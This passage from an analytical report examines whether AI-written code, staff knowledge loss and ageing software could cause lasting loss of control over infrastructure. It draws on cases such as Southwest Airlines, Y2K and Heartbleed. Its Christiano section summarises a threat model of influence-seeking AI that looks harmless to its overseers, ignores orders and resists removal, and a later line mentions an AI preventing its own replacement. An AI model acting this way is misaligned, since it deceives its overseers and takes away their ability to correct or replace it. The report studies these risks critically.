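| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1.1D − 28 | 280 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1D − 58 | 580 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1D − 16 | 160 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2D − 56 | 280 |

If the owner still wants 60 changes, the team has much more time for repair and can recover from a debt of almost 580. If the owner asks for 120, the team is as busy as before but adds debt twice as fast, and its tipping point falls to 160. Doubling the productivity of repair as well only returns the tipping point to its original 280. Repenning and Sterman found that firms tended to use their first gains to cut staff or raise targets, so an owner who keeps the workload at 60 may be unusual.

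Repairing code can also increase cognitive debt. If an agent reorganises 20,000 lines overnight, the program may be much better, but the one engineer who understood it has to learn it again. An owner could end up with hardly any technical debt and nobody who understands the system. This is perhaps the strongest reason to distinguish the two kinds of debt, because better code is not evidence that people understand it better.

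AI might help people catch up by explaining the code to them. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested this by asking people to read short pieces of code and answer four questions about each. Those with AI help averaged 3.22 correct answers and those without it 3.23. The AI users' reactions in a test of mental workload were 11.2 per cent slower, which suggests they were working harder. Both averages were close to the maximum of four, so AI had little room to improve the scores. Such help may be much more useful to somebody facing 100,000 unfamiliar lines than to somebody reading a single page.

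*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan for a larger comparison of human and AI code. The researchers will take problems that people fixed before 2021, return each project to its state just before the fix, and have agents solve the same problem. They will then compare the debt in the two versions and how it grows over later releases. This would supply the human baseline that Liu and colleagues lacked, but the plan contains no results yet. The agents may have an unfair advantage, because the human fixes are public and the models could have seen them in training. The study will also rely on automatic measures of code, so it will not show whether anybody understands the resulting code.

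On present evidence, the claim that AI inevitably writes less maintainable code is weak. The agents of early 2026 did so when nobody told them otherwise, but later agents with better feedback largely avoided one important symptom. The claim that people learn less about code when AI writes it has better support, although the experiments were short. How much understanding staff lose in practice will depend on how much time owners give them to read and question the agents' code. If agents become good enough to make every change people ask for, owners may decide they no longer need to understand the code, which raises a separate question about control.

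### How much of this reaches infrastructure

Most of the code in these studies is not infrastructure. Liu and colleagues examined popular public projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, languages common in web development and data analysis. The benchmark programs were small tools that one agent could build in a few hours. None of the studies covered power station controllers or a bank's COBOL, where a mistake can do far more damage and owners may insist on much stricter testing.

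Old systems also change slowly, so AI can write most of the new code and still have written little of the whole system. Suppose programmers replace 2 per cent of a payment system's lines each year. If AI writes 80 per cent of the replacements and nobody replaces the same line twice, it will have written about 8 per cent of the system after five years. For the other 92 per cent, the old problems of retirement and missing records matter much more than anything AI has added. The 8 per cent could still matter out of proportion to its size, as recent changes did in the telephone switch.

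AI-written code can reach an operator faster through its suppliers. A water company that writes no software may buy a billing system and install updates every month, and it cannot easily tell how much of either AI wrote. Liu and colleagues could find only the AI changes that somebody had labelled. The company could ask its supplier who understands each part of the program and how long a typical change takes. The answers would be more useful than the percentage of code that AI wrote.

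Replacing an old system could bring in far more machine-written code at once. If agents write the new system, the operator may get clean code and complete tests just as its staff's knowledge of the old program stops being useful. Before the new system goes live, the operator's own engineers could study the parts that move money or open valves, and leave the screens and monthly reports to the agents.

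## From many small declines to a general failure

Under premise 6, a struggling operator can no longer count on outside help, because its neighbours and suppliers are declining too. It is not obvious how problems that develop slowly and separately would make so many of them fail at the same time, or fail quickly.

### Slow decay and sudden cascades

In slow decay, people gradually lose the ability to change a system. Each change takes a little longer than the last, but the service keeps running. The owner has years to act and usually sees little reason to. In a sudden cascade, one failure causes others within minutes or days. Everybody notices the loss of service, but there is hardly any time to respond.

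In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse.

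Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure household devices and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, and governments cannot organise a common response. She allows for partial recoveries, so a good year would not prove that the decline had ended.

This is a thought experiment, and the paper offers no measurements of resilience. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity recovered after past civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also separate decisive from accumulative risks, but they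 note that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation is extremely unlikely.

The small harms Kasirzadeh describes are mostly social, and few involve old software. Her account is still useful here because it treats slow and sudden failure as two phases of one event. In the slow phase, a system becomes able to survive only smaller shocks. The fast phase begins when a shock is larger than the system can survive.

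### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A severe winter storm hit airlines across the United States just before Christmas 2022. Many recovered quickly, as the chair noted at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on the disruption, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). Southwest Airlines took longer, cancelling about 16,700 flights and stranding some two million passengers.

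Murray (2023), the president of Southwest's pilots' union, told the hearing that the union had been warning about crew-scheduling technology since 2014. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations because the airline could not reorganise its crews. Six weeks before the 2022 storm, Murray said on a podcast that Southwest was one thunderstorm or router failure away from "a complete meltdown". The airline's chief executive also told reporters in November 2022 that its growth had got ahead of its tools. This supports the union's account, which would be weaker evidence alone because unions have reasons to criticise management and one that issues warnings for eight years has a good chance of being right eventually.

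Southwest used a program that staff called Baker to reroute aircraft and passengers, and another, SkySolver, to reassign crews. Baker took little account of where crews were, so the two programs could produce conflicting plans. This caused few problems in ordinary weather. Watterson (2023), the chief operating officer, testified that between the start of the fourth quarter and the storm, the airline had completed 99.1 per cent of its flights, its best rate in several years.

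The storm then almost closed Southwest's operations in Denver and at Chicago Midway, the bases for a quarter of its flight crews. Crews generally worked three-day assignments, so a crew that could not start on the first day left later flights uncovered in other cities. Managers cancelled flights shortly before departure, faster than schedulers could record the changes. SkySolver could not reassign crews without current records, so staff matched crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. Pilots spent hours on hold trying to report where they were.

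According to Watterson, a weather problem had become a crew-scheduling problem by 24 December. Two days later the airline decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December, which gave it time to move crews and aircraft into place. It resumed its full schedule on 30 December.

An invented example shows why cutting flights can help even after the weather improves. Suppose schedulers can process 300 crew changes an hour and normal operations create 100. Every ten changes left waiting cause two more in the next hour, because unassigned crews miss later flights. A backlog of B changes then becomes:

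B + 0.2B + 100 − 300 = 1.2B − 200

Any backlog below 1,000 shrinks. If a storm leaves 800 changes waiting, 760 remain an hour later, and the staff eventually clear them all. But suppose the airline has since grown, so that normal operations create 200 changes an hour while the staff and software stay the same. Now only a backlog below 500 shrinks. After the same storm, the backlog rises from 800 to 860 in the first hour and keeps rising even after the weather clears. If the airline cancels two-thirds of its flights, normal operations create only about 67 changes an hour, and the backlog falls from 800 to about 727 in the first hour. In practice, cancelling flights also creates changes, and Murray complained that Southwest's cancellations separated many crews from their aircraft.

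In this example, passengers would not notice the slow phase. The airline would look bigger and busier, even as the largest storm it could survive got smaller.

### Which part was decay?

In its own review, Southwest Airlines (2023) named three main causes: too little winter equipment, waves of cancellations that forced staff to work by hand, and poor coordination between teams. The equipment shortage was unrelated to ageing software.

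SkySolver's part is harder to classify. Watterson described a "functional gap" in the program, according to Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* It was good at planning future changes, but it could not work through a large backlog of crew assignments that had already broken down, and it probably never could. Southwest had outgrown the program, which is closer to what Parnas called "lack of movement" than to damage from years of patching.

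The supplier developed an upgrade for such backlogs, and Southwest had installed it within months. If the code had decayed badly, changing it should have been slow and difficult. Murray also said that other airlines had used SkySolver during the storm without trouble, and he blamed Southwest's outdated practices and patchwork of systems. The airline's capacity to recover, relative to its size, had therefore declined much more than the program had.

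The chief executive went further and denied that the breakdown was a technology event, saying that weather and crew problems had overwhelmed the software. No regulator settled whether it was one. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) confirms that the $140 million penalty was for how the airline handled refunds, flight notifications and customer service.

According to the order, Southwest invested more than $1 billion in its operations after the breakdown, and its rank among the ten largest US airlines for completing flights rose from eighth in 2022 to third in the first nine months of 2025. Some of that investment might have happened anyway, because Southwest had begun a five-year modernisation plan before the storm. A better rank in ordinary conditions is also weak evidence of how the airline would handle another great storm, as the figures from late 2022 show.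 But Southwest clearly regained control, and the worst of the disruption lasted about ten days.

### How separate declines could coincide

Southwest was one company, and its passengers could book with other airlines. A general failure would require many operators to be in trouble at once. Suppose ten utilities each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of an essential system in any year. If the losses are independent and each utility regains control within the year, the chance that all ten lose it in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

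A shared cause can make a general failure far more likely. If an event that would disable all ten systems has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of a general failure is at least 1 per cent a year. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail because they share a component, a skill, a supplier or a defect.

Separate declines can also overlap without a shared cause if nobody repairs them. If utilities never regain control once they lose it, each has a 79 per cent chance of having lost it after 30 years, and there is about a 9 per cent chance that all ten have. Premise 6 therefore depends on how long each decline lasts as well as on what the operators share.

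Open-source components are the best-documented link between small declines and general failure. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. A large share of secure websites used OpenSSL, a free library, to encrypt their traffic, but it had only one full-time developer. Ten years later, a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. A single volunteer had maintained it for years, and whoever planted the back door had first spent about two years gaining his trust.

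These cases show that many organisations can depend on one or two overworked people, but not that the software they maintain will become impossible to repair. The OpenSSL developers released a fix on the day of the disclosure, and the altered version of XZ Utils had not reached most working systems when the tampering was discovered. Anyone can read open-source code and take over its maintenance, so it is conjecture that many essential components could lose their maintainers at once with nobody able to replace them.

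Systems that share no code could still be linked by their dependence on the same shrinking pool of specialists. GAO found that the US Treasury faced a shrinking pool of people who knew COBOL and assembly language. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, while 27 other states were struggling with unemployment systems in the same language. If each of those 28 states had needed 20 extra programmers and only 200 were available, most of the work would have had to wait, even if 200 was ample in a normal year. The idea that such a shortage would last for decades is conjecture, because higher pay could attract newcomers and AI can already translate some of the old code.

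The evidence on shared AI coding models is thinner. The five assistants that Liu and colleagues studied tended to leave the same broad kind of flaw. Kasirzadeh mentions a bug in one AI model causing failures in the systems that depend on it, but only as an illustration of how failures might spread. No study described here found the same serious AI-written fault in many power or payment systems. Operators could also come to depend on the same few models for repairs, and would then all lose that help if a model failed or was withdrawn. That is conjecture too, and a shared model might equally help them find a common fault in all their systems at once.

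Shared dates are the most predictable link. Many older programs count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and store the total as a 32-bit number. On 19 January 2038, the total will reach 2,147,483,647, the largest that fits. One second later, the number typically turns negative and the program reads the date as December 1901. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem did not expect pervasive problems in 2038, because it considered this a limit of particular software rather than a universal programming habit. Since then, however, related operating systems have spread to a vast number of small devices.

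Programs that work with future dates can reach the limit early, so the failures will not all come on one day. One that calculates the last payment on a 25-year mortgage would have reached it in 2013. Repairs have begun. In a comment on the economist John Quiggin's blog post *Y2K*, a programmer of embedded systems (computers built into other machines) described changing the number's format. One new format lasts until 2106 and another for about 290 billion years. Nobody seems to know how many devices still need the change, or how many of their makers are still in business to supply it.

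### Why declines may stay separate

Critical systems differ in age and design, which protects them from shared faults. Many American states, for example, had already stopped using COBOL by 2020. Even systems that share a product may use it differently, as the airlines with SkySolver did. Ten utilities with ten different controllers are much less likely to fail together, but each has to find and train its own experts. If they all used the same controller, they could share three experts, and a solution found at one would work at the others.

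Slow failures also give owners warning and time to respond, but some owners will waste that time. Southwest was still not ready fourteen months after its breakdown of October 2021, despite years of complaints from its pilots and an admission from its chief executive. An organisation caught in the capability trap may see a warning but have no staff to spare to act on it. "Dark debt" interactions may give no warning.

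Local breakdowns prompt repair, and this is a better reason to doubt premise 6. Southwest's supplier also offered its upgrade to other airlines, so one company's failure helped protect its competitors. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects. For declines to become general, breakdowns would have to spread faster than the lessons from them, or exhaust the people who could apply those lessons. That could happen if many operators reached the same limit within a few months, but it is much less likely if they fail one at a time over thirty years.

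People tend to repair whatever broke last, so this process can miss a weakness that has not yet caused a breakdown anywhere. Still, premise 6 has less evidence than the premises about individual systems. OpenSSL and XZ Utils show that one fault can briefly threaten many operators, and the veterans' health records show that one operator can struggle for decades. None of these cases shows many operators losing the ability to repair their systems over the same decades.

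### The year 2000 problem

The closest thing to a test of a shared defect came at the end of 1999. In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored only the last two digits of a year. They expected the resulting problems to disappear as owners upgraded their machines, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, an earlier report from the same Senate committee. But many programs stayed in use much longer than expected. In 2000, a program that subtracted a birth year of 40 from a current year of 00 would calculate a 60-year-old's age as minus 40.

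Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's international work on the Y2K defect in the mid-1990s, called it a possible common point of failure for a huge number of systems (Thomas, 2017, in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). In the Gulf Times, he recalled faults in the computers that controlled factories and offshore oil platforms, and one that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. A tenth of Visa's card machines could not accept cards that expired after 1999.

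The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem. There was no major disruption when the date came, although some Medicare payments were late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary.

Quiggin (2005) disagreed, arguing in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He pointed out that countries and businesses that had done very little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Many small businesses and schools did nothing. Quiggin thought that most owners should have waited and fixed whatever failed. He argued that few did so because managers who spent too much could credit the repairs for the lack of trouble, while those who spent too little risked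 being blamed for any failure.

The Senate committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that late starters had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using tools and lessons from countries that started earlier. Some had turned their computers' clocks back, and others had extra staff ready to run things by hand. Quiggin replied that if borrowing from the early starters had worked so well, Australia should have done it too.

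Nobody can now settle how much of the spending was needed. Quiggin complained that neither Australia nor the United States had weighed the costs against the benefits afterwards, and *A precautionary tale* (2002) also noted that there was little discussion of whether the expense was justified. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Quiggin accepted that a few critical systems needed exact dates and had to be repaired in advance, and Thomas's examples are mostly of that sort. The experience of schools and small shops is good evidence that checking every microwave oven was pointless, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened to a large bank that did nothing.

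The episode is mostly reassuring on premise 6. Organisations worldwide found and repaired a shared defect in old programs, including many whose original programmers had presumably left. In the process, some made their first complete inventory of their systems or documented them for the first time.

Some of the repairs were themselves shortcuts. Instead of adding two digits to every date, programmers often made a program infer the century from the two-digit year. With a "pivot" of 30, for example, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Such a repair fails when the pivot year arrives. Programs with different pivots can also interpret the same date differently. A program with a pivot of 30 reads 40 as 1940, while one with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2040.

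A gradual loss of understanding would be much harder to correct than the date problem. An owner in 1998 knew what the defect was and when it would matter. Programmers could search for it, set the clock on a test copy to 1 January 2000 and see what broke. They could usually correct a date without knowing why the rest of the program was written the way it was. The work also had an end, and the deadline forced directors to fund it when they might otherwise have put it off for another year.

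A shortage of people who understand a payment system has no clear starting date, and searching the code won't reveal it. An owner could gauge it roughly by asking the team to make a routine change while its most experienced engineer is away, and repeating the exercise every year. If the change took two weeks the first time and five weeks three years later, the owner would have evidence of a decline, but still no deadline forcing anyone to act on it.

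## Loss of control and whether it could be permanent

If an owner ignores a shortage of knowledgeable staff for ten years, recovery may be very expensive, but it is usually possible with enough money and patience. Under premise 7, no available effort could make up for what people have lost. Whether that is plausible depends on what they have lost and what still works.

### Four outcomes at a pension office

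Suppose parliament raises pensions for everyone over 80, and the office that pays them runs on software its staff no longer understand. It could end up in any of these positions:

- The system stops, and nobody gets a pension.
- The system runs, but nobody can change it, so people over 80 get the old amount.
- An AI model makes the change correctly, but no person at the office could have made it.
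- Somebody changes the system, but nobody can tell whether it now pays what parliament voted for.

A pension office can lose control of its system without any interruption to its service, because payments still arrive on the usual day as long as the system keeps running.

Staff know when they can't change a system, but a wrong change that nobody can check is harder to notice, because everyone involved may believe it worked. This is unlikely in a pension office, where a clerk can check a payment against the law, and more likely where nobody has written down the right answer. If a water company uses a program to decide which mains to replace first, it may wait twenty years to find out whether the order was a good one, and even then it will not know how a different order would have turned out.

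Control, as defined at the start, means being able to change a system on purpose and in time. An owner who cannot tell whether the result is what she wanted is not changing the system on purpose, however quickly the changes are made. The definition does not settle whether people have control when only machines can make the changes.

### Christiano's account of a world nobody understands

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how people could lose control of society while their lives seemed to improve. He started from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning can try enormous numbers of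 strategies, so it favours goals that people can measure. Software meant to reduce crime might eventually suppress complaints instead.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Then the system becomes too complex for people to understand, and they hand the job of finding and fixing its problems to machines as well, which again optimize for something measurable. People are getting richer during this time, so there may be no moment when most agree that things have gone wrong. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

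Incentives start the drift in this account, and people can't correct it because the software is opaque. Voters could object if they could see how the software was reducing complaints. It would matter much less that nobody understood the software if it optimized for what people actually wanted.

The second half of Christiano's post concerns AI systems that seek influence. They are useful and look harmless for as long as that gains them influence, and their overseers cannot tell them from harmless ones. People come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and a war or natural disaster might set off such a failure. Christiano also thought that people could lose control without any visible catastrophe, when military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it. In these scenarios, opacity hides the danger, but the loss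 is permanent because the systems are too capable for people to remove.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this kind of delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. He said people could not undo it because they would have no other options and because the system could stop them. A decaying billing program might leave its owner without other options for a time, but it will not resist being replaced. Since the owner can keep trying to replace it, a permanent loss of control over old software would need a different explanation.

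In the comments on his post, Christiano added that the period of partial loss of control could look brief to an onlooker, perhaps about a year, and that he expected people to avoid catastrophe in the median case. He was thus describing a much faster process than the decay of a payment system over thirty years. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, replied that partial loss of control would not last. He argued that if AI systems still mostly did what people wanted, people would use them to repair the damage, and that if people had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. His argument is encouraging for cases of slower decay, because an owner with cooperative AI could use it to study and repair old code long before losing control completely.

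### Gradual disempowerment

Opacity matters even less in the gradual disempowerment argument, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. They argued that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If machines do all this more cheaply, institutions can grow without serving people. Decision-makers who keep humans involved lose out to those who don't. Political resistance may also weaken, because companies that profit from automation have reason to influence governments and public opinion in its favour.

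The public can lose control of infrastructure even when engineers can still understand and change its software, because it can lose its influence over the ministers who direct those engineers. Suppose a country's government programs are all clear and well documented, but automated companies pay almost all the taxes and want the electricity grid to supply data centres before homes. Engineers could change the grid's software in an afternoon to put homes first, but ministers don't ask them to because the government's income depends on the companies.

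Kulveit and colleagues therefore provide little support for the idea that poorly understood software causes a permanent loss of control. But their argument does suggest how a technically reversible loss could last if nobody able to pay for the repair wanted it. The argument is a forecast, and it assumes that people who still had votes and property would fail to use them in time. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe depends on a similar failure to respond.

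### If only AI understands the code

Ministers decide what pensions should be and rely on other people to do the rest; they have never read the programs that pay them. On the most favourable view, AI changes only who does the work. The pensions office can write the new rule on one page, have one model change the program and another look for errors, and compare the old and new payments for every pensioner. For some programs, it could also demand a computer-checked proof that the code does what the written rule requires. People would have to understand the rule and the check, but both may be far shorter than the program. Changes that once took months could take a day, so the office might have more control than before, by this report's definition.

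The opposing case is that the older kind of delegation was safe because a minister who distrusted one group of engineers could ask another, which had trained elsewhere and had its own reputation to protect. If every engineer is an AI model from one of a few suppliers, a second opinion may be worth much less. Suppose two models each miss 10 out of every 100 faulty changes. If their mistakes are independent, only about one change will get past both, but if they learned from the same material and have the same blind spots, both may miss the same ten, and adding a third similar model will not help.

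The written rule may also leave out something that everyone took for granted, such as the effect of a husband's pension on his wife's benefit. Engineers who knew the program might have asked about it. An office could refuse any change that none of its employees understand, but it would then lose most of what AI offers. A company that did the same might lose customers to competitors that accept such changes.

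The favourable view is convincing for pensions and payments, where people can say what the right result is and check it without the model that made the change. It is weak for the choice of water mains, where people may only be able to check the program with another program. In both cases, control also depends on being able to do without a particular model. An office that could not replace its supplier, or get through a month without it, would depend on the supplier and the model for whatever control it had.

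### Hanson's argument about decay

The economist Robin Hanson has a more general reason to worry about permanent loss. He worked as a software engineer for nine years and came to think that complex systems decay as they adapt. In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he told the philosopher Agnes Callard that adapting a program to something new usually takes matching changes in several parts. Anyone who later changes one of those parts must change the others too. He thought rules on salaries and rules on travel expenses could become tied together in much the same way. Reorganising a program helps for a while, but in his view people eventually throw it away and start again.

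Hanson extended this pattern to legal systems, firms and empires in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that each of them decays, but that industries and the living world as a whole keep improving because newcomers replace whatever has decayed. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he said of old companies, "We keep replacing them, so society stays healthy," and suggested that software may need to be replaced in the same way. But if governments, markets and cultures merged into one integrated world system, no newcomer would be left outside to replace it. Hanson raised this as an open question.

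Hanson's claim about software rests mostly on experience. When Callard asked why programmers don't make changes that avoid these ties, he said he had no good answer, but that it becomes obvious to anyone who writes a lot of software. The merging clusters in the telephone switch support his claim. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, whom Hanson quotes in *Why Does Software Rot?*, offered the operating system Linux and the web server Apache as counterexamples. Programmers have patched both heavily for decades, and Lemire thought Linux had become thousands of times more flexible.

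Hanson replied that such systems last because their basic architecture still suits the problem, and that people must start again when they need a different one. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless somebody can say in advance which changes count as architectural. Hanson also thinks very few systems survive 40 to 50 years without complete replacement, according to Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*. Five of the 11 federal systems on GAO's list are more than 50 years old. They are in poor condition, but they show that a system can decay for a long time without collapsing.

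The best evidence suggests that companies do not become more likely to disappear as they age. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared within roughly a decade, however long its members had already been listed. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. After a merger, another company may keep the staff and the computers, so many of the companies that disappeared probably continued to operate under new owners.

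Hanson accepts that a firm's risk of death does not depend on its age, and relies instead on research showing that older firms grow more slowly. Slower growth could be a sign of decay, but a firm may also slow down because it has already reached most of its possible customers.

Evidence on states is closer to his view. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and that some states lasted for millennia. The study covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk may have levelled off because old states learned to renew themselves, or because the fragile ones had already gone. One of the researchers, quoted by the University of Exeter, said that some societies had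 survived crises by reinventing themselves.

Hanson's argument depends on renewal from inside being rare or temporary. His own account includes a famous case, the emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law, which Napoleon later adapted and spread across Europe. In another Overcoming Bias post, he also accepted that species able to live in many environments seem to keep adapting for ages without decay. Decay therefore seems avoidable, although he suspected that avoiding it requires large evolutionary trade-offs.

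The last step, from many decaying systems to a single system with no replacement, is the weakest. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a summary of Hanson's later work, he thinks cultures vary far less than they used to and now hardly ever die. Readers of Overcoming Bias have objected that the world is still far from a single culture and that something usually replaces what decays. Software is even less unified. A replacement only has to come from outside the failing program, and it can come from the same country, as it did when 22 American states abandoned COBOL.

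Shared connections between systems could be harder to replace than any single program. *Disposable software* (Seth's Blog, 2026) argues that AI often makes it easier to write new software than to maintain old software, but that the network around an organisation persists. A programmer might write a better payment system in a month, but it would be useless until banks and shops connected to it. If every bank in the world used one set of rules for exchanging payments, and they could change those rules only by acting together, Hanson's worry would apply much better to the rules than to the programs.

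Callard suggested another way out, which was to stop changing. Hanson answered that a society that stops changing loses to outsiders who keep improving. A single world system would have no such outsiders, at least on Earth, so his objection is much weaker in the case he thinks is most dangerous. Software would still need some changes, because machines wear out and certificates expire, but it could change far less than it does now.

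### Three barriers to recovery

Permanent loss needs something that keeps blocking recovery. There are three main candidates:

- **Missing knowledge:** nobody available knows how to repair or replace the system, or can find out.
- **Missing resources:** people know what to do but lack the workers, equipment, energy or money.
- **Dependence:** people know what to do and could afford it, but they cannot survive the interruption it would involve.

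The money to maintain software could run out if the population shrinks, because much of the cost stays the same however many people use it. If a water billing system costs $100 million a year to maintain, a fall from 50 million customers to 10 million raises the annual cost per customer from $2 to $10. Scalable Path reports Hanson's fear that whole layers of software could collapse as customers disappear, leaving only the most essential. People would presumably keep paying for critical infrastructure longer than for most other things, so many services would get worse long before the water supply was threatened.

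People who depend on a service can get through an interruption if the service is restored before they run out of ways to manage without it, such as stores, savings or manual work. If a city can manage for ten days with tankers and bottled water, a week-long repair to its water supply is unpleasant, but a two-month repair is a disaster, even if the engineers know exactly what to do.

A sudden stop is easy to notice but leaves the least time for repair. A system that still works but cannot be changed leaves much more time, because people can build a replacement alongside it. The barriers to regaining control can also reinforce one another. When people depend on a system that must never stop, engineers may be unable to experiment with it and so learn what they need to know to change it.

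### Every COBOL specialist disappears

If everyone who can read COBOL vanished tonight, and AI models could no longer use the language either, the programs would still run as usual tomorrow morning. Banks would settle their accounts and pensions would arrive. The manuals, compilers and source code would all still exist, and millions of people could still program in other languages.

The immediate danger is that a program fails in the first few weeks, before anyone has learned enough to repair it. After that, the main problem is a shortage of engineers. Suppose a country has 2,000 essential COBOL programs, and two engineers need a year to learn each one well enough to change it. That is 4,000 engineer-years of work, which would take 500 engineers eight years or 2,000 engineers two years. The government would have to decide which programs came first and might have to delay new laws that required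 changes to the others.

Some of the knowledge would never come back, including many of the reasons behind old decisions. The new engineers would be reviving what Naur called dead programs. But none of the barriers to recovery looks permanent. People can learn COBOL from books and train more engineers while most of the systems keep running. If AI models could still be used to work with COBOL, the recovery could be far quicker.

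### Every AI maintainer becomes unavailable

Some decades from now, a country could have relied on AI models for nearly all its software maintenance for a generation. All of the models might then become unavailable at once, perhaps because of a war or because somebody discovers a dangerous fault they share. If this happened today, many programmers could return to work they used to do, but by then most of them would have retired or died.

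Suppose AI models had been making 1,000 changes a week to the payment network, and the few remaining engineers can make 50. If only 30 of the weekly changes are compulsory, the engineers can cope by dropping optional ones. If 200 are compulsory, they fall behind by 150 a week, or 7,800 in a year. Even if they double their capacity every two years by training others, they need four years to reach 200 a week, and the network has to survive until then. A country that had used AI to make its systems simpler and more stable would be much better placed than one that had used it to change them faster.

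Lack of knowledge is a more serious barrier here than in the COBOL case, because the general skill of maintaining software has declined along with knowledge of particular programs. That skill may still be easier to relearn than weapons design, since a beginner can write a small program and see immediately whether it works.

The models are also software, so copies may survive. They would stay unavailable for decades only if something destroyed every usable copy, deprived people of the machines to run them, or made people too afraid to use them. The most dangerous case is a circular dependence. If the grid needs AI to run and the data centres that run the AI need the grid, a long blackout could disable both. Forster's Mending Apparatus had the same weakness. One data centre with its own generators and a few engineers who had practised a restart could break the circle, but somebody would have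 to set it up before the blackout.

This scenario is the strongest candidate for a very long loss of control, because all three barriers rise together. Even so, people would only have to restore enough water, food and electricity to stay alive while they relearned how to do the rest of the models' work.

### Rebuilding from the task

People who doubt premise 7 can therefore reply that rebuilding requires understanding the task, not the old code. Engineers know what a water system has to do, and people supplied cities with water before they had computers. A government that had lost its pension software could pay everyone over 65 the same amount from a list of names, which would be unfair to many people but would let them buy food.

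The reply is strongest when a simpler version of the service is good enough, and weaker when the old system holds information that people can't work out from the task. Somebody who understands banking perfectly still doesn't know how much money each customer had yesterday. If only the old program can read the account records, engineers have to translate them before a new program can use them. Some tasks have also developed alongside the software. A grid that balances millions of solar panels and batteries every second may have no manual version to go back to, so engineers might have to disconnect many of them and supply less electricity.

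Rebuilding also takes a long time, and owners often give up halfway. Willison described how pressure to deliver can force a new system into use with only a few functions, leaving the owner to maintain two systems. Hanson pointed out that an old system can keep growing while programmers build its successor. If an old system has 300 functions and gains 10 a year, a team that rebuilds 40 a year will catch up after ten years. If the old system stopped growing, the same team would finish in seven and a half. So a system that nobody can change is in one respect easier to replace, if people can live with what it does now.

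People who no longer understand a system's code can ordinarily replace the system, so the loss need not be permanent. Replacement does not help if they need the service back sooner than they can rebuild it, or can no longer say what the system should do. It also fails if an AI system actively prevents its own replacement, but that danger comes from the AI's goals and abilities and has little to do with old code.

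The loss of control would permanently end civilisation only if essential services failed across the world and stayed down for longer than people could live on stores and simpler methods. The survivors would also have to be unable to rebuild even crude versions, either because books, working machines and practical skills disappeared before people could pass them on, or because something kept stopping them, as Christiano's AI systems might. No region could be left with the means to start again or help the others. If any of these conditions were not met, people might be far poorer for generations and lose much that they valued, but they could still recover. Even Hanson, who predicts that the present civilisation will collapse, does not predict extinction, and he has written that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find other ways to adapt.
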